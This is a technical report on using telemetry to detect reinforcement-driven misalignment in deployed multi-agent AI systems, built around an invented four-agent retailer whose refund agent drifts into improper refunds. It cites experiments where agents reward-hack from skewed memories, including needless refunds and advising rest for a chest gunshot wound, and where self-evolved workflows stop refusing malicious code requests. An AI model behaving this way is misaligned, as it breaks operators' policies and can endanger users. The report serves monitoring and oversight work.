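# Telemetry for detecting reinforcement-driven misalignment in deployed multi-agent systems

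## How feedback changes agents in use, and what telemetry can see

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database or a payment system, and acting on what they return. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass work, messages or memory to one another. Often one agent acts as a router and assigns work to the others. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a router with three specialists, for database queries, compliance checks and cost analysis. A run is one task, from the request to the final result.

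Many multi-agent systems keep learning after deployment. To improve the service, operators collect ratings and task scores, store records of successful runs, and let the agents draw on them in later runs. But ratings and scores measure only part of what operators and users want, so feedback can gradually push the agents away from those goals while the usual metrics look good. To notice this, operators have to rely largely on telemetry, the data that a running system automatically records and sends elsewhere for analysis.

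Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that no mature infrastructure yet exists to monitor agents at their present volume. They report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. The US standards institute NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to list the open problems in monitoring AI systems after release, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods.

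### Traces, metrics and dashboards

A program produces telemetry only where engineers have added code that emits a record whenever the program does something of interest. Adding this code is called instrumentation. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many software vendors support, provides tools to generate and export these records, while other products store and display them.

A trace is the ordered record of every model call, tool call and handoff in one run. It consists of nested spans, one for each operation, so the span for an agent's whole turn contains the spans for its model and tool calls. A metric is a number that summarises many operations over a period; OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives a service's error rate and request rate as examples. A dashboard shows a set of metrics on one screen. Its builders choose those metrics in advance, according to Google's *Monitoring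 Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, so it can show only what they thought to measure.

Even a trace may show that an agent ran without error but not what the customer asked or what the agent replied. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording agents, has fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the type of any error and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). By default, a trace leaves out the agent's instructions and the text of its messages unless the operator switches those fields on.

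### How good feedback makes behaviour more frequent

Reinforcement, in the broad sense needed here, is any process that makes a behaviour more frequent because good feedback followed it. Developers use it in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A system in use can produce the same effect with its weights frozen. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a compact description. An agent has components θ = (M, mem, T, W): the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order in which steps take place. It carries out a task and leaves a trajectory τ, the sequence of its actions and their results. Feedback r arrives, and an update rule f produces the agent that will face the next task:

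θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The rule may change any of the components. If it only adds an entry to memory, M stays the same, as do the model name and version in every trace. The agent still acts differently, because the model reads the new entry before it answers. A team that checks only its release log will not find the cause.

The outcome then depends on r, the rewarded score. This is the measured quantity that the loop pushes up, such as user ratings or the marks a second model gives each answer. The intended goal is what operators and users want, and no single number captures it. The loop is useful while the score and the goal rise together. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score by means that do not serve the goal. The term does not imply that the agent intends this. A memory that keeps whatever scored well is enough to cause it, because it stores high-scoring shortcuts along with good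 work.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes such a loop in a system that ranked content for users. The system was meant to show relevant and useful content, but it was rewarded for clicks. The model learned which items drew quick clicks and showed more of them, users clicked, and the next round of training amplified the pattern. Clicks rose, the model's accuracy measures held steady, and the infrastructure metrics showed no problems. Meanwhile, the content became more sensational and repetitive, and user retention fell. Nobody detected the problem for several weeks. Pandey recounts the episode from experience and gives no figures, and the system was a recommender that its owners retrained, not a group of language-model agents. The account makes the mechanism clear but cannot show how often deployed agents develop the same problem.

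### Fault, drift and misalignment

A fault is a breakage, such as a service timing out, a file going missing or a tool returning rubbish. Its effects can look like normal operation. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from a personal-assistant system that Wu ran, in which a logging bug wrote an error page into a cache. A language model read the cache and turned the error text into a confident industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Pandey recounts a plainer case, in which a customer-profile service began to time out and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. The system applied its eligibility rules to these values as though they were complete, and wrong approvals increased for one group of requests while the system logs showed no failures.

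Drift is a lasting change in behaviour, good or bad, measured against a fixed baseline. Suppose an agent writes up meetings, users give higher ratings to notes that open with the decisions taken, and after a month nearly all its notes open that way. Any measure that compares this month's notes with the first month's will register a change, though nobody has a reason to undo it. Rath instead defines "agent drift" as progressive degradation. This definition assumes that all drift is harmful, when an operator needs to find out whether a particular change is.

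Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the system's operators and users intend, though elsewhere the word often refers to a model's goals. It can occur without drift. Suppose someone sets an invoice-screening agent's limit to 50,000 in its instructions when the company's limit is 5,000. From its first run, the agent passes invoices it should stop, at the same rate every week. Comparing later weeks with launch week doesn't reveal the error because it was already present at launch.

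A well-known public case looks similar. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The error could have happened without any earlier change in the chatbot. The system had no component that checked the chatbot's statements against the airline's actual policies.

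Faults, drift and misalignment produced by feedback can occur together, as in Pandey's profile service, where a fault led to approvals that nobody wanted. But they call for different responses. An engineer repairs a fault, while drift needs someone to examine it and decide what to do. Misalignment produced by feedback tends to return after a correction unless the operator also changes what the feedback loop rewards.

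### An invented example: four agents and a refund policy

This example and its figures are invented. A retailer uses four agents for customer service. A router passes each request to the right agent. A billing agent answers questions about charges. A refund agent decides on refunds and can order the payment. A reviewer checks each reply before it goes out. Together they handle 10,000 runs a week. Customers rate the service from one to five stars, and the system saves highly rated runs to a shared memory, which the agents consult when they get a similar request. The retailer's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase.

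About 1,500 runs a week concern refunds, and in 300 of them the customer is not eligible. In the first week, the refund agent mistakenly pays 20 of those 300. Suppose nine in ten ineligible customers give a high rating if they are paid, and one in ten does if refused. The system then saves 18 of the 20 improper refunds and 28 of the 280 correct refusals to memory. Improper refunds were 7% of the agent's decisions on ineligible customers, but they are 39% of those saved. The next week, when a customer writes on day 45, the refund agent finds precedents for paying. The reviewer consults the same memory, so it finds them too and has less and less reason to object.

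By the twelfth week, the refund agent pays 100 of the 300 ineligible customers. The system saves 90 of these improper refunds and 20 correct refusals as precedents, so 82% of the week's new precedents for ineligible customers are improper refunds. No one has edited an instruction or updated a model. The system is repeating what customers rate highly, as it was designed to do.

Each of these customers got what they wanted, but the system broke a limit that the retailer meant to keep, and customers who accept a refusal now get worse terms than those who happen to write on a lucky day. When operators and individual users want different things, somebody has to write down whose wishes govern which cases before any measurement can count as a measurement of misalignment. The refund policy does that here, but many deployments have nothing so definite. Shao and colleagues saw a simulated service agent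 come to link refunds with high ratings in much this way, so the mechanism is plausible, but the speed and size of the effect here are assumptions.

### Why the usual figures stay good

If a team can measure only four things about a service, Google recommends latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how close the service is to capacity). Teams that run agents commonly add completion rate, the share of runs that finish.

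None of these metrics is likely to change when an agent in the retailer's system issues improper refunds, because they measure whether the software works, and it does. An improper refund uses the same tools as a proper one and takes about as long. It may even be quicker than a refusal, since customers tend to argue when refused. The payment system accepts the order and reports success, so the error rate stays flat. The run ends with a reply and a closed request, so it counts as complete. Traffic and saturation depend on how many customers write in.

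The rewarded score improves, but only slightly. If each of the 80 additional refunds turns a two-star rating into a five-star one, the average over 10,000 runs rises by 0.024 stars. If all eligible customers get their refunds, the total rises from 1,220 to 1,300 a week. A finance team might notice this 7% increase, but a good sales month could also produce it.

People who run large services already know this. Google's definition of an error includes a response that reports success but carries the wrong content, and according to the chapter, only end-to-end tests can detect such cases. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the right shoes in the basket. A test can check the basket because the right answer is known, but when an agent weighs a customer's story against a policy, someone must first establish the right answer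 for each run, and the trace will not contain it.

Bajaj classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The cases come from court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, which favour harm serious enough to leave a public record, so the percentage should not be read as a rate for ordinary operation. Wu followed a single system with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks for eight weeks and documented 22 incidents. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the tests and health checks kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, so the 70% does not measure how common silent failures are. These incidents are good evidence that output can be bad for a long time (up to 60 days in Wu's case) while metrics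 look normal. However, most of them were faults of one sort or another, and they provide no evidence about how often feedback is the cause.

### What the retailer needs to find out

The retailer's dashboard doesn't show which customers were ineligible for refunds, so the retailer can't use it to count the 20 and 100 improper refunds. To detect a change in behaviour, the retailer must record the purchase date and the decision for each run, and keep the early weeks as a baseline.

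Neither the baseline nor the ratings can show whether the change is bad. A rise in refunds could reflect a batch of faulty kettles, in which case the agents are doing their job. To find out, the retailer needs a reference score, which separately measures what it and its customers want and stays out of the feedback loop. For example, an auditor could check a sample of refunds against the written policy.

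Something other than feedback may have caused the change. The model's supplier may have changed something in the same month, a colleague may have reworded the refund agent's instructions, or a holiday may have brought in more late returns. Each cause needs a different fix. If the cause is the shared memory, a stricter instruction may work for a while, but the agent will still be drawing on stored precedents that conflict with it.

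With 300 ineligible requests a week and a constant refund rate of one in fifteen, the weekly number of refunds typically varies by about four in either direction by chance. An increase from 20 to 24 could therefore easily be chance, but a climb to 100 over twelve weeks is too large for that. The climb would show only that behaviour changed, and the retailer would still have to show that the change was unwanted and that the memory caused it.

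## Listing the feedback loops and deciding what to record

The retailer can trace improper refunds to its shared memory only if it has logged what went into that memory and what came out. Logging both requires knowing beforehand that the memory is a feedback loop, a path through which the results of past runs change the system's later behavior. The first task is therefore to list every such path.

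A team can start by listing everything that persists after a run ends. For each item, the team records what writes to it, what determines whether something gets written, and which agents read it. The retailer's shared memory and the agents' instructions both belong on the list. If a manager reads the worst-rated conversations every Friday and softens the refund agent's instructions, the manager is also part of a feedback loop, although no software logs what the manager does.

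The four components in the update rule of Shao and colleagues, the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, give the team four routes to check. Over a series of tasks, the rule becomes

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

where i numbers the tasks, and θ, τ and r again stand for the agent, its actions and the feedback. Each version of the agent builds on the one before, so a single run can influence all later ones. Designers try to choose an f that makes the total utility over all tasks, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ), as large as possible, and utility usually means task performance. A limit such as the 30-day refund rule has no place in that sum unless someone puts it into the feedback.

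Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when this process leads to unwanted or harmful results, and they tested all four routes. A multi-agent system has a fifth route, because agents can also imitate one another.

### Memory

Memory is the easiest route to test because only the model's input text changes, not its weights. Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into written strategies and reads them before new tasks. They ran it on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of 50 software problems, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code such as ransomware. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without its memory but only 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, the share of requests on which a judge model counted the attack as successful, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The share of 50 test problems the agent solved also rose,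 from 46% to 60%.

The memories came from ordinary bug-fixing, and nobody had rewarded the agent for writing malicious code, so the result is a side effect of memory rather than an example of reward hacking. However, the prompt in the runs with memory also included repeated instructions to learn from earlier successes, while the prompt in the runs without memory only described a helpful coding assistant. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the memories from the effect of those instructions.

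Shao and colleagues tested reward hacking itself. In what they call deployment-time reward hacking, an agent picks up a shortcut from its memory because it accompanied high scores in the past, and uses it even where it harms the user or another stakeholder. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model received three past successes, three past failures and a new request, in the prompt format of AgentNet, a multi-agent framework with a memory of past runs.

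In one service case, refunds had a 99.5% success rate in the memory, and explaining policy had a 2% rate. When a customer asked only what the exchange policy was, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, the memory showed that users disliked being sent to hospital for complaints that turned out to be minor. When a user then reported a bullet wound in the chest, the same model recommended rest, steady breathing and water.

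Shao and colleagues summarise the result as unsafe behaviour in more than 60% of cases. The seven models they tested averaged 71.8% over three runs, but the models differed widely. In the one run for which they give full counts, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39. The rate also varied by type of case, with 63 of 70 answers unsafe in customer service and 22 of 70 in finance when summed across the seven models. When the researchers left the memory empty, no model acted unsafely in any case, even though the prompt still defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. That definition alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour.

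The 60% may not apply to real systems because the tests were artificial. The researchers wrote the memories by hand and made the lesson in them extreme. In the service example, the prompt contained no refund policy that the model could have weighed against the scores. The experiment shows what models do once a memory is badly skewed, but not how often memories become that skewed in use. The grading seems sound because human judges disagreed with the judge model on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

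Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case design on 11 newer models. Their results weaken part of the original finding. In the sales cases, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers 40% to 80% of the time without memory, so memory cannot account for all the unsafe answers there. In customer service, the same ten models gave unsafe answers 0% or 10% of the time without memory and 90% to 100% of the time with it. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas.

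This repeat is not independent, because the two papers share several authors and use the same judge model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a proposal for supervising self-improving systems, also reuses the four scenarios. Liu and colleagues finished their evaluation in January 2026, so it covers none of the models released since. The evidence that a skewed memory can make a capable model hand out refunds is strong for this kind of case, but all of it comes from one small set of cases.

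Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the memory grew by itself. A model playing a customer wrote a request, a service agent chose an action, and an evaluator returned a score and a comment, which went into the agent's memory. The cycle ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, the researchers found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it came to associate refunds with high ratings.

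With ten test queries, each one moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and a single simulated history cannot show how often such a jump would occur. The feedback in the simulation is also unclear, because the evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues print for it gives a high score only to a sales representative who lies about a drone, while the conversations they describe are about refunds. Operators can still learn from the episode that a memory can change behaviour abruptly, after one event. The researchers found that event because they had recorded the action, its rating and its place in the sequence.

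### Model, tools and workflow

Changes to weights tended to take effect more gradually. Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them, and is rewarded based on the results of running the code. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested was less safe after this training than before, and in two 200-step training runs that they checked every ten steps, safety declined bit by bit. One model with seven billion weights still improved from 64.8% to 74.4% on a mathematics test. The researchers looked through the problems another model had set itself and found nothing harmful, so screening the training data would not have revealed the decline in safety.

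This route exists wherever an operator retrains a model on its own runs. It can also exist at the supplier, where the operator can't see it and may notice only that the model's name has changed.

Agents can also write small programs as tools and keep them for later tasks. In one case that Shao and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a tool to make two folders of configuration files identical. The user later asked it to update one database file in the live system. The agent reused the tool, which had worked properly for the first task but would now have deleted every file in the live folder that had no counterpart in the source. Across 25 pairs of tasks, in which the second was similar to the first but sensitive, eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

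When Liu and colleagues ran 25 such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unsafe in 40% of them, although it had resisted every skewed memory. A good result on one route therefore doesn't justify leaving another off the list. The tool tests are less direct evidence about feedback, however, because no rating pushed the agents to reuse a tool that had worked once and was still available.

A workflow also includes the rules for combining the results of several agents or model calls. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that tries many workflows and keeps those that score best, to improve a system's results on programming exercises. The system began with a single model call. After 20 rounds of search, it made three attempts at each problem and used another call to choose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of malicious requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack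 success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The selecting step tended to prefer the most complete answer, which for a malicious request is usually the most harmful one. In the researchers' example, two attempts only pretended to contact an attacker's server, the third actually contacted it, and the selecting step chose the third. Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, and each attempt came from the same model with the same habits as before, so the effect appears only when one looks at the attempts as a group.

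The same model's refusal rate also fell from 46.3% to 11.9% after it built up a memory. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model was more susceptible to changes in workflow than in memory. Attack success and the proportional fall in refusals support this conclusion, but the refusal rate fell by more percentage points with memory. The ranking is too uncertain for an operator to use in deciding which of the two to monitor first.

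In all these tests, task performance improved or held roughly steady while the agents became less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety.

### Imitation between agents

Agents can pick up a habit by imitating each other, even if it never passes through a shared memory. Suppose the retailer's billing agent receives summaries of how the refund agent closed its cases, and the cases that ended in a refund are marked as having a satisfied customer. The billing agent starts to offer refunds to people who only asked about a charge, even though its instructions, model and tools have not changed since last month and the shared memory may contain no billing case of this kind.

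This route needs to be logged separately because it runs through ordinary messages between agents. A team that records only what enters and leaves the memory will see the billing agent's behaviour change but won't find the cause in its log. The team also needs to record which agents saw which outputs, and when. How strongly agents copy each other has to be measured across the whole group.

### The fields each route requires

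Each route calls for different fields, and the team should record them for every run, whether or not anything went wrong.

| Route | What can change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, including add-on adapters | Exact name of the model that answered; version of any retraining and of the data behind it |
| Memory | Stored runs, strategies and success rates | Memory version at the start; entries each agent retrieved; entries the run added, changed or deleted |
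| Tools | Tools that agents write or adopt | Tool version; the run that created it; the inputs and result of each call |
| Workflow | Instructions, order of steps, rules for choosing | Version of instructions and workflow; path taken; rejected answers where a step chooses among several |
| Imitation | Messages and visible results | Sender and receiver of each message; other agents' outputs that the receiver could see |

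For all five routes, the system should also log a run identifier, which every agent attaches to everything it records, and the feedback itself, with its value, source, arrival time and destination. The destination matters because a star rating reinforces behaviour if it decides what the system stores in memory, but not by itself if it only appears on a dashboard. These two cases look the same in a log that holds only the number of stars.

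Ratings often arrive hours after a run ends, so the logging system must let them be attached later. It should also record when a rating is missing. Shao and colleagues point out that, in the medical example, patients who suffered badly from wrong reassurance might never leave a rating. If the system ignores missing ratings, reassurance looks better than it is.

Recording the memory's version number is useful but not enough. The retailer's memory gains new entries every week, and most are irrelevant to any given request. In the 100-round simulation, a single refund set off a change. To find the entry behind such a change, the team needs to record the identifiers of the entries each agent retrieved in each run, and link each entry to the run it came from.

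The wording of the instructions should also have a version number, for a similar reason. Shao and colleagues added a short reminder that memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself, and the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. If someone adds or deletes a sentence like this and the change isn't logged, the team may attribute its effect to the memory instead of the prompt.

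Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a system can switch on for some requests, so the model version alone may not identify which weights produced a response. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists four things to record for each adapter: what it covers, how it came into use, in which situations it is active, and how to undo it.

Shao and colleagues recommend that operators record every change an agent makes to itself in a log that nobody can alter, and keep earlier versions to restore if needed. They present this as necessary but not sufficient. The log also needs some facts that do not pass through the agents. If the purchase date in the record comes from the refund agent's own summary, an agent that misreads dates will produce a log in which its decisions look correct. The retailer should take the date from its order database instead.

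### One refund, written down

The following record is invented, like the rest of the refund example. It describes a run from the twelfth week in which a customer asks for a refund 45 days after buying.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and conversation | R12-07316, in conversation C-5521 |
| Request | Refund, 45 days after purchase (from the order database) |
| Policy check | Not eligible, limit 30 days (computed outside the agents) |
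| Models | Same model for all four agents, unchanged since week 1 |
| Instructions | Refund agent version 3, reviewer version 2, unchanged since week 1 |
| Workflow and tools | Workflow version 1, payment tool version 4, unchanged since week 1 |
| Memory at start | Version 12.3 |
| Entries the refund agent retrieved | W01-0412, W07-2290, W11-3051 |
| Entries the reviewer retrieved | W01-0412, W11-3051 |
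| Messages | Router to refund agent; refund agent to reviewer; reviewer to customer |
| Action | Refund of £40 paid |
| Feedback | Five stars from the customer, two hours after the run |
| Where the feedback went | Weekly average; shared memory, as new entry W12-4406 |
| Full text kept | Yes, under the rule that keeps all refund requests |

A standard dashboard would show only a successful run with a happy customer. The record also shows that the agent read three precedents and then made a payment the policy forbids, and it includes a new precedent that other runs may read next week. An engineer can trace entry W01-0412 to a first-week run in which the refund agent paid a customer on day 38. The reviewer read the same entry, so its approval was not a useful independent check.

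Because the versions did not change, some other explanations are less likely. If the refund agent's instructions had gone from version 3 to version 4 in week 8, the team would check that edit first.

Even so, the record does not prove that the precedents caused the payment. By the twelfth week, most new precedents for ineligible customers are improper refunds, so almost any run about a late return will retrieve at least one, even when the agent would have paid without it. The team can find out whether the precedents mattered only by replaying such runs without them, and it needs their identifiers to know which ones to remove.

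### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry's draft standard covers a fair part of this record. It has fields for the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, and any data source the agent uses. It also records the requested model separately from the model that answered. A program may request "gpt-4" and get its answer from "gpt-4-0613", and a change in the second name is often the only visible sign that a supplier has switched versions. The standard calls for retrained models to have a more specific name than the original model.

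The April 2026 specification has no operation for writing to a memory or receiving feedback, the steps that matter most in a feedback loop. Its eight kinds of operation include chatting with a model, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving data. The retailer could log the refund agent's search for precedents as a retrieval, but there is no dedicated operation for recording when a five-star rating becomes a new precedent. A copy of the specification from the end of that month adds OpenTelemetry's span for a whole workflow, which helps show the order of steps.

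The standard is still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, this repository still describes the conventions as in development but now defines memory operations. A draft by a contributor, nagkumar91 (2026), for a memory product called mem0 shows what fields for these operations could hold, including an entry's identifier and scope, the search query, the number of results, and whether an update merged with the old entry or overwrote it. The number of results would not be enough for the retailer, which needs to know which entries the agents read.

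Another vendor, Greptime (2026), lists an event for evaluation results among the recent additions to the standard. The retailer can use it to record ratings and judges' marks in the trace. But you can't tell from a score alone whether the system learned from it. OpenTelemetry lets programs attach their own fields, so the retailer can add where each rating was sent and the memory entry it produced. Later versions may define official fields for the same purpose, so the retailer should keep a written list of its own field names and what they mean.

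Old and new field names can also coexist. The specification advises that programs instrumented under version 1.36 or earlier keep sending the old fields unless the operator opts in to the new ones. If the retailer built its four agents at different times, two of them may report the same event type under different names, and a query for only one name will miss the events recorded under the other.

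Identifiers cause similar trouble. In the AI modules of Drupal, a system for building websites, developers marked related calls with prefixed tags, and each dashboard or debugging tool had to interpret the prefixes itself. One update introduced a prefix that no existing tool could read. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* proposes using OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier instead. The retailer should record separate identifiers for the conversation and the run, because a customer may ask about a charge and then request a refund in the same conversation.

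### Cost and sampling

If the record above takes 2 kilobytes, 10,000 runs a week produce 20 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. The full text of every message takes much more space. If the model calls in one run take in and produce a total of 30,000 tokens, or about 120 kilobytes, the retailer would store 1.2 gigabytes a week. That is still manageable, but a service with ten million runs would store 1.2 terabytes. Much of this text is repeated, because each model call receives the conversation so far as input. Storing each message once and referring to it by identifier avoids most of the duplication.

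Operators who can't keep the full text of everything usually keep a sample. The choice of sample affects every figure they later compute from it. Engineers often keep the traces of failed runs, since these help them find bugs. No improper refund would be among them, because each one ends without an error. Keeping only low-rated runs, or only high-rated ones, distorts the picture in opposite directions. With the numbers of the refund example, the share of ineligible customers who receive a refund would look like this:

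| Runs kept | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 of 300 (7%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Low-rated runs only | 2 of 254 (1%) | 10 of 190 (5%) |
| High-rated runs only | 18 of 46 (39%) | 90 of 110 (82%) |

A team that keeps only complaints would put the rate in week 12 at one in twenty, when it is really one in three. Ineligible customers who get refunds seldom complain, so the sample misses most of those cases. A team that keeps only successes would think that most ineligible customers were already getting refunds. The shared memory also keeps only successes, so anyone who browses it to find out how the agents behave will get the numbers in the bottom row.

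Both biased samples here show the trend, but a biased sample does so reliably only while customers' rating habits stay the same. Suppose the agents behave in week 12 exactly as in week 1, but customers have become more patient, and two in ten give a high rating after a refusal instead of one in ten. The high-rated sample now holds 18 improper refunds and 56 correct refusals. The share of improper refunds in the sample drops from 39% to 24%, although the agents' behavior has not changed. Any metric computed from this sample will combine the effects of what the agents do and how people rate it.

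The remedy is to choose runs by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The retailer can keep the small record for every run, and the full text for all 1,500 refund requests and a random 5% of the other 8,500 runs. This gives 1,925 full traces a week instead of 10,000. Each run from the 5% sample then counts twenty times in estimates about the whole service. These weights depend on the probability that each trace was selected, so the record needs to include it.

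All agents in a run must also make the same choice about whether to record it. If four agents each keep a random 10% of their work independently, the chance of keeping all four parts of a given run is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the retailer would get about one complete trace a week. Deriving the choice from the run identifier solves this, because every agent then makes the same choice.

OpenTelemetry names five fields that can be important for sampling decisions and should be available when a span begins: the operation type, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these shows whether a customer wants a refund, so to keep all refund requests, the retailer has to hold each trace briefly until the router has classified the request, then decide whether to keep it. Waiting for the rating as well would be technically easy, but using it to decide which traces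 to keep would bring the bias back.

### Personal data

The text most useful for finding out why an agent paid is also the most likely to contain names, addresses and the reason a customer is short of money. For this reason, an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any instrumentation that captured prompts and replies to include a way to turn capture off. The current version leaves capture off by default. Shao and colleagues recommend automatically removing personal details and keeping only essential data.

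Careless removal can delete data that the metrics depend on. If a filter deletes all dates, for example, the retailer cannot tell which refunds broke the 30-day rule. Before deleting the dates, the retailer can calculate and store the number of days since purchase, such as 45. It can also store the amount and the type of request as separate fields. It can then compute most of the metrics without customer text, and only the people who audit individual cases need access to that text.

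A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with customers' requests to have their data deleted. One solution is to keep the messages in a separate store that allows deletion, and to put only randomly chosen identifiers in the permanent log. After the retailer deletes a conversation, the log still shows that the refund agent read entry W01-0412 before it paid, but nobody can use that identifier to look up what the customer wrote. Deletions need to cover the shared memory too, because it also contains customers' conversations and agents read them in later runs. The log should record each deletion from the memory, since removing precedents can change the agents' behaviour just as adding them can.

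The agents should have no access to the telemetry store. If their search for precedents covers the logs, any logged run can become a precedent, whatever its rating, and the monitoring creates a new feedback loop. The agents should not have access to audit results either, because audits lose their value as an independent check once the agents can learn from them.

Retention periods need to be considered early because many companies delete detailed logs after 30 days. A retailer that does this will have no records left from the first week when its refund agent starts behaving suspiciously in the twelfth. It should exempt the small records from deletion, along with a random sample of first-week conversations with personal details removed.

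## Measuring change against a fixed baseline

The retailer needs a numerical measure of how far later weeks differ from its first-week baseline, and a limit above which someone investigates. Several of the methods come from factory quality control and credit scoring. They carry over to agents fairly well, but most of the evidence for this comes from simulations.

### Choosing the baseline

A baseline must be large enough to contain the behaviour in question. If an agent pays an improper refund in 2% of runs, about two-thirds of 20-run samples will contain no improper refunds. A sample of 500 runs will contain ten on average, but the measured rate will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points by chance. With 2,000 runs, the typical error falls to 0.3 points.

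Collecting a large baseline takes time, and the feedback loop keeps running during collection. If improper refunds start rising in the first week, a four-week baseline includes part of the rise and makes later increases look smaller. The retailer can avoid this by blocking new entries to the shared memory until it has enough baseline runs. The agents can still read the memory, and all the baseline runs come from the same unchanged system.

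The mix of requests can also change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and May 2026, the share of interviews for software and engineering roles rose from 17% to 27%. A shift like that can move an average even if the agent treats each kind of applicant as before. The retailer should therefore compare this week's late returns with the first week's, rather than comparing all requests together.

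The scorer must also stay the same, or the retailer may mistake a change in scoring for a change in the agent's behaviour. In the interview study, one reviewer scored nearly all the recordings until 21 May, when a second reviewer joined and marked the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw scores showed almost no trend over the five months. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. They could adjust the scores only because the first reviewer scored part of every batch.

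If the retailer uses a judge model, it should treat each new version of the model as a new reviewer. It should record the judge's version with every score and have each new version rescore the stored first-week conversations before relying on that version's scores.

### Probe tasks

A probe task is a fixed test task that the operator runs at intervals and whose results never reach the agents. Because the requests are the same every time, changes in the mix of requests don't affect the comparison.

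The retailer could write 40 test requests. Some customers would ask on day 10 and others on day 29, 31 or 45, with reasons that varied in how moving they were. Ten would ask only about delivery charges. The agents could read the current memory but not add to it, and a dummy payment tool would record payments without making them. If the system saved a test request to memory by mistake, the agents would find their earlier answer the next time they received it.

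In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) tested this approach on 99 agents, each of which answered as a particular member of the US Congress after reading some of that member's tweets. They asked every agent the same questions 25 times for each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. The set included 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics, and 100 on candy and chocolate as a control. The underlying model never changed, so any real shift had to come from the growing store of tweets.

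A permutation test can check whether an agent changed between two dates. It first measures the distance between the agent's average answers on the two dates. It then shuffles the individual answers between the dates at random, many times over, and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test requires no assumptions about how the answers vary.

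On the health questions, the largest shifts clustered around the Covid-19 pandemic (p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker for politics (p = 0.11) and absent for candy (p = 0.96). But the test also detected changes in the agents' answers about candy that no event explained. In simulations, it flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents when it should have flagged 5%. So a significant result on the refund probes is not enough by itself. The retailer should also check whether the refund answers moved more than the answers about delivery charges.

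These agents only answered questions, and nobody rated them, so the experiment shows that probes can detect the effect of a changing memory but does not show that they can detect reward hacking. Compute is not much of an obstacle. The 247,500 answers for one set of questions at one date took about three hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and the retailer's 40 requests, each repeated 25 times, would produce only 1,000 answers.

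How often to run the probes depends on how fast the system changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the interviewing agent's current state was as large as the biggest change they had seen around any release. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt changes, some of which happened when the firm had logged no release. Weekly probes would be a reasonable starting point.

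Probes cover only the situations their writer thought of. The retailer also needs to measure ordinary runs, where customers may have found an argument that isn't in any of the 40 requests.

### Similarity of texts

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

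cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

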